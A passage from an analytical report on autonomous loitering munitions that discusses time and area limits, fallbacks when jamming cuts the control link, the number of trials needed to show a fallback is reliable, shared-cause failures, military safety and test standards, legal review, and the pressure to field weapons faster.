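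The 2023 version also leaves a gap for defensive weapons. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from senior review, and they may now defend an installation remotely over a network. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. A gun several kilometres from its operator may meet that definition but lose supervision if someone jams the network. The terminate-or-ask rule would still apply when the gun reached its limits, but the definition does not require it to stop firing if it loses contact with its operator.

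Even a simple fallback for a lost control link can fail. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The aircraft should have returned to base automatically, but it flew about 37 kilometres towards Washington and entered the capital's restricted airspace before operators regained control through another ground station. The Navy blamed a software problem and grounded its other Fire Scouts.

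The helicopter was unarmed and nobody was hurt. Its operators recovered it because a second station could reach it, which might not be possible over enemy territory. The independent monitor described earlier would be a better backup for a munition.

### Can an enemy force aborts by jamming?

Armed forces most want autonomy where the enemy jams communications, because remotely controlled weapons work badly there. The same jamming may prevent a munition from referring a decision to an operator. If munitions always abort when they lose the link, an enemy with a cheap jammer can defeat an expensive one without hitting it.

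The effect of jamming depends on what the commander has made conditional on the link. A munition with a fixed half-hour limit can keep searching after the link fails but must stop when the half-hour ends. Jamming prevents anyone from extending that limit or calling the munition off. A munition that needs a regular signal to confirm that the area is clear stops attacking soon after jamming begins.

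In the earlier search for missile launchers, a munition that searches for the full half-hour has a 53 percent chance of a correct attack if the launchers are present. If the munition depends on the signal and jamming starts at minute five, that chance falls to about 12 percent, and the chance of a wrong attack falls from 6.6 to 1.5 percent. If the launchers have left, the chance of a wrong attack falls from 9.5 to 1.7 percent, and the commander loses nothing by the abort. Jamming therefore does the most military damage when the intelligence is good, and much less when it is stale.

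#### Approval before the link fails

A person can also choose the target while the link still works and let the weapon finish the attack alone. Ukraine has used this method widely. The operator of a small attack drone marks a vehicle on the video, and software on the drone keeps steering towards it if jamming cuts the signal during the approach. This makes the drone semi-autonomous under the American definitions.

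Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would cut the average number of drones a unit needs for each hit from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half. These estimates do not come from a controlled trial, and conditions vary greatly along the front, but even a much smaller improvement would give commanders a strong reason to adopt the technology.

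Prior approval also greatly shortens the period in which nobody can intervene. If the link fails one kilometre from the target, a drone flying at 50 metres a second will arrive in 20 seconds. An abort in the last five seconds would come too late even with a working link, so the people responsible for the attack lose 15 seconds of control. In the radar mission, they would lose half an hour if jamming began when the munition entered the square.

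The software follows a vehicle by its appearance, so smoke or a similar vehicle crossing in front may still cause the drone to lock on to the wrong object and hit it. The drone should break off if the match becomes doubtful, because searching for another target would turn it into an autonomous weapon. Some developers appear willing to allow this. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had already operated autonomously against Russian targets on a small scale, though outsiders would find the manufacturer's claim hard to verify.

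Prior approval does not solve the problem for the radar munition, because nobody knows where the radars are when the munition is launched. An operator could approve an attack on a radar that transmits while the link is up, but the mission exists largely because the radars may stay silent until later.

#### A link that jamming cannot reach

Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that unwind an optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming cannot affect the fibre, so the operator keeps a clear picture and can abort until it is too late to stop the attack. This preserves human judgement better than any automatic fallback. But the fibre is heavy and can snag or break. A munition flying at 150 kilometres an hour would need about 125 kilometres of fibre for a 20-minute transit and a 30-minute search, so fibre suits short attacks much better than long searches.

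Relay aircraft and directional antennas can make radio links harder to jam. Planners could also have the munition leave the jammed area briefly, request the operator's approval, and return if it is granted. In the example, a ten-kilometre trip each way would take eight minutes, so the munition would have to leave well before its time ran out. It would also have to stay within the wider area that the commander approved for flight only.

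#### Extensions approved in advance

Before launch, the commander could authorise a short extension for use only if the munition loses contact and meets certain conditions. For example, the extension might allow ten more minutes of search if the munition's sensors and navigation are working well. This is predictable, and the munition needs no link to apply it.

The commander has to include the ten-minute extension in the initial risk estimate, though. At the invented rate of change used earlier, searching 100 square kilometres for 40 minutes instead of 30 raises the chance of a relevant change from 4.9 to 6.4 percent. To keep the risk at 5 percent, the commander would have to shrink the area to about 77 square kilometres. The munition should also be unable to renew the extension, because repeated renewals would leave it with no time limit.

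An enemy could exploit this arrangement too, by jamming the link so that the munition gets more time and searches for longer, possibly after civilians have returned to the area. It would be safer to grant the extra ten minutes whether or not the link works, which would make the extension an ordinary part of the time limit.

#### Accepting the abort

A weapon that stops when no answer comes can leave forces undefended. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came.

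A system that protects people from incoming missiles may need authority to act without an operator's approval, within very tight limits on its targets. There is less reason to give the same authority to a munition that searches for targets, because the commander can usually send another one later. If a jammer has cut the link to the munition, the commander can also attack the jammer, whose transmissions reveal its position. But the munition should not switch to attacking the jammer on its own unless jammers were among its approved targets, since an enemy could place one beside a hospital.

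## Testing and judging the limits and the fallback

Anyone deciding whether to approve or rely on the radar munition has four claims to check. Each needs its own evidence, because even a perfect fallback is useless if the munition never detects that its time has run out.

| Claim | Most useful methods | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The limits suit the mission | Analysis of surveys and likely lookalikes | Changes that planners have never seen |
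| The munition detects a breach in time | Mathematical proof, simulation, fault injection | Wrong assumptions about the aircraft or the jamming |
| The fallback works | Fault injection, bench tests of the fuze, live flights | Faults that nobody thought to cause |
| The operator can respond | Unannounced exercises with ordinary crews | The fear and fatigue of a real war |

Testers can easily neglect the claim about limits, because it concerns the battlefield more than the weapon. Observers could check the rate assumed in the earlier examples, one relevant change per thousand square kilometres per hour, by watching similar areas from the air. They would need about 3,000 square kilometre-hours of watching without seeing a change to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was no higher. That is 60 half-hour watches over squares the size of the one in the example. A rate measured over quiet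 farmland would not apply to farmland on an evacuation route.

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose. Testers can connect the munition's real computer to simulated sensors, run a simulated mission to minute 28, and then freeze the computer's clock, shift its satellite position by two kilometres or cut its power for half a second. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends an interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, insert software faults and override control algorithms. It also acknowledges that such tests may not capture the complexity of real conditions. Live flights are still necessary, at least to test physical events such as a warhead landing in soft mud.

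The guidebook also recommends putting a runtime monitor around the software under test, so that testers can try riskier manoeuvres without losing the aircraft. The results then apply to the software and the monitor together, so a manufacturer who removed the monitor before production, to save weight or money, would have to test again.

Exercises with operators need to measure more than average reaction time. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, has evaluators consider how well users can predict a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. A simple check is to freeze an exercise at minute 29 and ask the operator what the munition will do next.

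Technical measures of performance may also not correlate directly with operational performance, as CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, points out. A component such as a monitor could catch every simulated boundary crossing and still be a poor safeguard if the turns it triggered regularly took the munition over a village.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a fallback works with probability *R* each time and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that every trial succeeds is *Rⁿ*. After a run with no failures, testers can claim 95 percent confidence in a reliability of at least *R* if

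*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *R*

A fallback worse than *R* would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing the trials without a failure. If testers plan to allow one failure, they need considerably more trials.

| Reliability to show with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

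A fallback that fails almost one time in ten could still succeed thirty times in a row. The table lists 2,995 tests for 99.9 percent reliability. Nobody is likely to crash that many loitering munitions to check one fallback, so claims of 99.9 percent have to rest partly on simulation and component tests.

A run without failures is also hard to achieve. A fallback that is 99 percent reliable has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without one, and a fallback that is 99.9 percent reliable has a 74 percent chance. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to explain a failure away, for instance by blaming the test equipment. Testers should settle the number of trials and the definition of a failure before they start.

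Only trials that use the fallback count. If 5 percent of missions need it, testers would have to fly about 5,980 ordinary missions to see it used 299 times, so they have to trigger it deliberately. Different situations also need separate evidence. The earlier table of fallbacks over farmland, town and sea had 12 cells, and testing each one 299 times would take 3,588 trials.

The gap between the proving-ground test results for self-destructing mines and the dud counts in Kuwait suggests that running more trials does not make up for testing in the wrong conditions.

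### Faults that also disable the fallback

If 5 percent of missions need the fallback and it fails 1 percent of the time, one mission in 2,000 ends badly. This multiplication assumes that whatever triggers the fallback has no effect on whether it works. Suppose instead that a share *s* of the demands come from a fault that also disables the fallback, which otherwise fails with probability *q*. If a proportion *p* of missions need the fallback, the chance of a bad ending is

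*p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*]

With *s* at one in ten, this gives 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one mission in 183. A force that flew 10,000 such missions would expect about 55 bad endings instead of five.

| Demands from a fault that also disables the fallback | Fallback otherwise fails 1% of the time | Fallback otherwise fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 mission in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
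| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,005 | 1 in 1,820 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 183 | 1 in 198 |

When one demand in ten has a shared cause, making the fallback itself ten times better barely changes the result. Removing the shared cause would help much more.

Testers can easily miss conditions that both trigger the fallback and disable it. If they trigger the fallback 299 times by letting the timer expire on a healthy munition, they may record a perfect score and learn nothing about such conditions. If they drew the triggers from the faults and situations that occur in war, and one in ten of these disabled the fallback, 30 trials would have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one failure. A small test with a realistic mix of triggers can therefore reveal more than a large one that relies on whichever trigger is convenient.

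Nobody knows the realistic mix in advance, but engineers can start on paper by listing every component the fallback needs and every component whose failure would trigger it. Anything on both lists is a shared cause. On the radar munition, the battery, the main processor and the position estimate would probably appear on both. The fallback could have its own battery and processor, but two batteries side by side can still burn in the same fire, so engineers need to inspect the aircraft as well as the wiring diagram.

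### The standard for stray rockets

Test ranges have long had to stop rockets, missiles and drones that fly off course. The main American standard for the equipment that does this is RCC 319, the Range Safety Group's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard*, which military ranges and NASA both use. It sets a reliability goal of 99.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the same figure for commercial launches, and NASA had the same goal for the system that could destroy the Space Shuttle's boosters.

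The regulations refer to a *predicted* reliability, so engineers don't have to destroy 2,995 rockets to demonstrate it. They calculate it from the reliability of the components using a statistically valid model. They must account for storage, transport, handling and maintenance, and look for any single failure that could disable the system. They also test components under harsher conditions than they expect in flight. This approach has worked well enough for ranges to keep it, but the calculation omits any failure the engineers overlook, such as a shared cause that makes several components fail together.

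The rules for the ground equipment that sends the destruct command also require that no single failure prevent a necessary command or cause an unwanted one. The same rule would be sensible for a munition's fallback, because commanders who lose many munitions to false alarms may ask engineers to disable the fallback.

RCC 319 is a useful benchmark, but a test range is a much easier environment than a battlefield because range staff clear the ground, track the vehicle independently and usually control the radio spectrum. The closest equivalent to a munition is the newer automated flight termination unit, which carries its own rules and destroys a straying rocket without a command from the ground. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) offers launch companies a way to comply with the rules for one class of flight safety system, but excludes software such as that on an automated unit. According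 to the notice, an appendix to an earlier edition of RCC 319 typically covers that software for highly reliable systems.

### What the safety frameworks ask

The 2023 directive requires system safety in line with MIL-STD-882E, the American military's general safety standard. Under that standard, engineers list hazards and rate each one by severity and probability. Any hazard that could kill someone is rated "catastrophic". The example probability bands in the standard's appendix apply to the life of an item, which for a munition with one warhead is one mission.

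If every failed fallback killed someone, which overstates the danger, a rate of one in 2,000 would fall in the "remote" band and count as a serious risk. A rate of one in 183 would be "occasional" and count as a high risk, which a more senior official would have to accept. A shared cause can change who must take responsibility for the weapon, if the engineers find it before they rate the risk.

The standard treats software differently because past failures are a poor guide to the probability that new code will fail. It bases the required amount of checking on how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. Software that could kill without anyone being able to intervene needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Engineers can do this for a small monitor, but hardly for a neural network. The standard has no special rule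 about leaving an operating envelope, so engineers have to identify hazards such as "keeps attacking after its time limit" and add them to the list themselves.

The Pentagon's test manual requires test plans to account for conditions that may push a system outside its expected parameters and quantified bounds. Testers must also combine live systems with simulation to explore failure states safely, and support ways to disengage a fielded system or return it to a safer mode. Some of the test data must stay hidden from the developers. Hiding the planned faults would also help when testing fallbacks, since a contractor who knows which faults the testers will inject can prepare for only those.

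The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. This is a significant gap because engineers often use reinforcement learning to train flight controllers. The directive's testing requirements still apply to weapons that use these methods, but testers have less guidance on how to meet them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports earlier testing of AI but, unlike a manual, does not bind programmes.

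Britain's JSP 936, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2024, covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons. It implements the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, one of which calls for regular review and testing of a system's acceptable performance limits, particularly when the system learns or is deployed in a new context. That principle suits a planned move from desert to city better than a munition about to cross a limit in flight.

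The University of York's SACE guidance on the safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments deals most directly with how to judge limits and fallbacks. It calls for developers to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. For operation outside the intended context, developers have to work out how the system might leave that context, show that it can detect this, and justify what it does next. SACE is civilian guidance and binds no army, but these are also the right questions for a weapon that leaves its operating limits. A weapon developer would find them hard to answer, because where no safe outcome exists, the safety case has to defend the least harmful one.

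### Senior review and legal review

The Department of Defense requires the senior officials who approve an autonomous weapon to verify, before it is fielded, that monitoring will detect changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. An unmodified munition that encounters a new kind of jammer would not clearly need a new review, even though its fallback might no longer work. The directive partly closes this gap by requiring the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in the weapon's environment that require more testing.

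Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether the use of any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. American directives require similar legal reviews. According to the ICRC's commentary on the article, reviewers should consider the weapon's normal use as they anticipate it at the time of the review, and need not foresee every possible misuse.

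Normal use of a munition that searches for targets includes reaching its time limit without finding one and losing its radio link near an enemy who jams. Legal reviewers should therefore ask for test results on the fallback as well as on accuracy. They can also approve a weapon with conditions. For example, they could limit the munition to use at sea if tests showed that it could divert safely over water but gave no good evidence that it could do so over towns.

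### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can see little of this process. The Pentagon does not routinely publish the results of its senior reviews, so the public cannot tell which fallbacks officials have accepted or how much test evidence they saw. Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their legal reviews, and few do. The Pentagon's operational test office publishes a version of its annual report to Congress, but detailed findings are often classified or restricted.

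Most public test results are for related technology, such as NASA's Safeguard and the Guardrails flights on the X-62A. Much of the best evidence about weapons in use, including the Patriot inquiries and the counts of dud mines, is public because something went wrong.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew that a munition aborts its attack after 15 minutes without satellite navigation could defeat it by jamming the signal for that long. But a government could publish the number of trials, the kinds of fault that testers injected, the definition of a failure and the number of failures without revealing any such threshold. A summary such as "299 trials, 90 with navigation faults, two failures" would be informative to legislators but of little use to an enemy.

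### Retesting after a software update

An update can break a fallback that previously worked. The Department of Defense requires testers to check whether changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests have degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and must look for new operating states.

The munition might have six such states: transit, search, attack, hold, divert and disarmed. That makes 30 possible moves from one state to another, and the software should forbid many of them, such as going from disarmed to attack. An update that added the hold state to the other five would create ten of these moves. An engineer who tested only whether the munition could hold might not discover that it resumed its attack when the hold ended, even though its permission had expired.

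The directive provides for extra tests of each new or revised operating state, and possibly new operational tests of the whole weapon if the permitted moves between states change. Both depend on direction from the Pentagon's operational test office. If that office is busy or understaffed, it could let an important change through with only the basic checks.

Frequent updates make full retesting impractical. A team that updated its software every month and repeated 299 live trials each time would run 3,588 trials a year. The separate monitor described earlier avoids much of this work, as would a separate fallback. Testers would still need to run some tests on the complete weapon because a new search pattern, for example, could drain the battery the fallback depends on.

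AI tools that write code will probably make updates more frequent. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified input and require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models they used. The rules are sensible, but a reviewer who approves many plausible changes a day may develop the same automation bias as a weapon's operator.

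### Fewer testers and faster fielding

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed weapons delivery, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The order did not cancel operational tests, most of which the armed services run themselves. But the directive relies on this office to set standards for realistic testing, approve plans for major programmes and judge whether the tests have produced enough evidence, and with half the staff it can question fewer of the services' claims.

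The problem extends beyond staff numbers to equipment and experience. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes much of the test infrastructure as outdated and realistic simulation tools as undeveloped or in their infancy. Military testers and autonomy specialists often lack experience in each other's field.

The pressure to field weapons has grown. It was already visible in Replicator, a 2023 plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) said the plan presented immense technological and personnel challenges. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had created a direct-reporting manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth announced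 the command in September 2026, and it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

The department has serious reasons to hurry. Hegseth argues that cheap, mass-produced drones can defeat expensive older weapons, and the new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on an attack or defence than the enemy does. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the unpublished targeting doctrine also cites rivals' advances in AI. The doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

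The guidebook fairly describes a dilemma in which commanders urgently want an autonomous system that could save lives in a coming operation, but it has behaved in unintended ways several times and nobody has tested it in some of the conditions they expect. The guidebook leaves open whether they should use it. If they refuse, soldiers may die because a useful weapon is still on a test range. That is a good reason to accept less evidence about how often a weapon hits its target, since a miss mainly wastes a munition, but a weaker reason to skip tests of the fallback, because a failed fallback can kill civilians or the soldiers the weapon was meant to protect.

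A force that needs the munition soon could field it early with tight limits, such as ten minutes over open water, and relax them as evidence accumulates. Missions would then supply some of the missing trials. At the 5 percent rate used above, 1,000 missions would use the fallback about 50 times, and if it worked every time, that would support a reliability of about 94 percent. But a munition that fails may leave no record, and analysts who counted only the munitions that returned data would overestimate the fallback's reliability.

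CNAS also suggests that the Pentagon save time by adapting test-safety rules, which reflect the danger to crews, for uncrewed aircraft. With inert warheads and an empty range, testers could then crash more munitions, as tests of a fallback require.

### Can anyone test against an enemy?

All the trial numbers above are valid only if conditions in war resemble those in the test, and an enemy will try to make sure that they don't. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces. It also notes that adversaries conceal data about their plans and capabilities and try to mislead American observers. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that 299 successes are no evidence of how the system will perform on the three-hundredth flight, when the enemy switches on a jammer that no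 tester has seen.

Operating limits reduce the number of combinations of conditions that testers have to cover. Suppose ten conditions matter, such as visibility, wind and the number of objects that resemble the target, and each has five possible settings. That makes almost 9.8 million combinations. If the operating envelope permits only two settings of each, 1,024 remain. Testers can reduce the work further with combinatorial testing, which the Pentagon's manual mentions. Many faults appear when two settings coincide, and six well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings among ten two-setting conditions. Testers would still have to repeat each test, and they could miss a fault that appears only when three settings coincide.

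Testers can also use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and searches for the worst case instead of sampling typical ones. A red team that uses a false satellite signal to move the munition out of its square has found a real weakness, even if a random test would have been unlikely to include that attack. If the team finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret because it depends on the team's skill and how long it tried.

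Operating limits reduce the need to test the attack more than the need to test the fallback. If a commander forbids attacks in fog, nobody needs to know how well the munition performs in them. But the fallback has to work when fog arrives unexpectedly, the satellite signal is false and the link is down. Tighter limits may even cause the munition to use the fallback more often.

Designers can compensate by making the fallback depend on as little as possible. Self-deactivation only requires a component to run out, whereas diversion requires a position estimate, which an enemy can corrupt. Tests of self-deactivation can therefore concentrate on heat, cold, shock, ageing and damage. The munition should attempt diversion first, because that keeps the explosive away from people, but assessors should have more confidence in self-deactivation.
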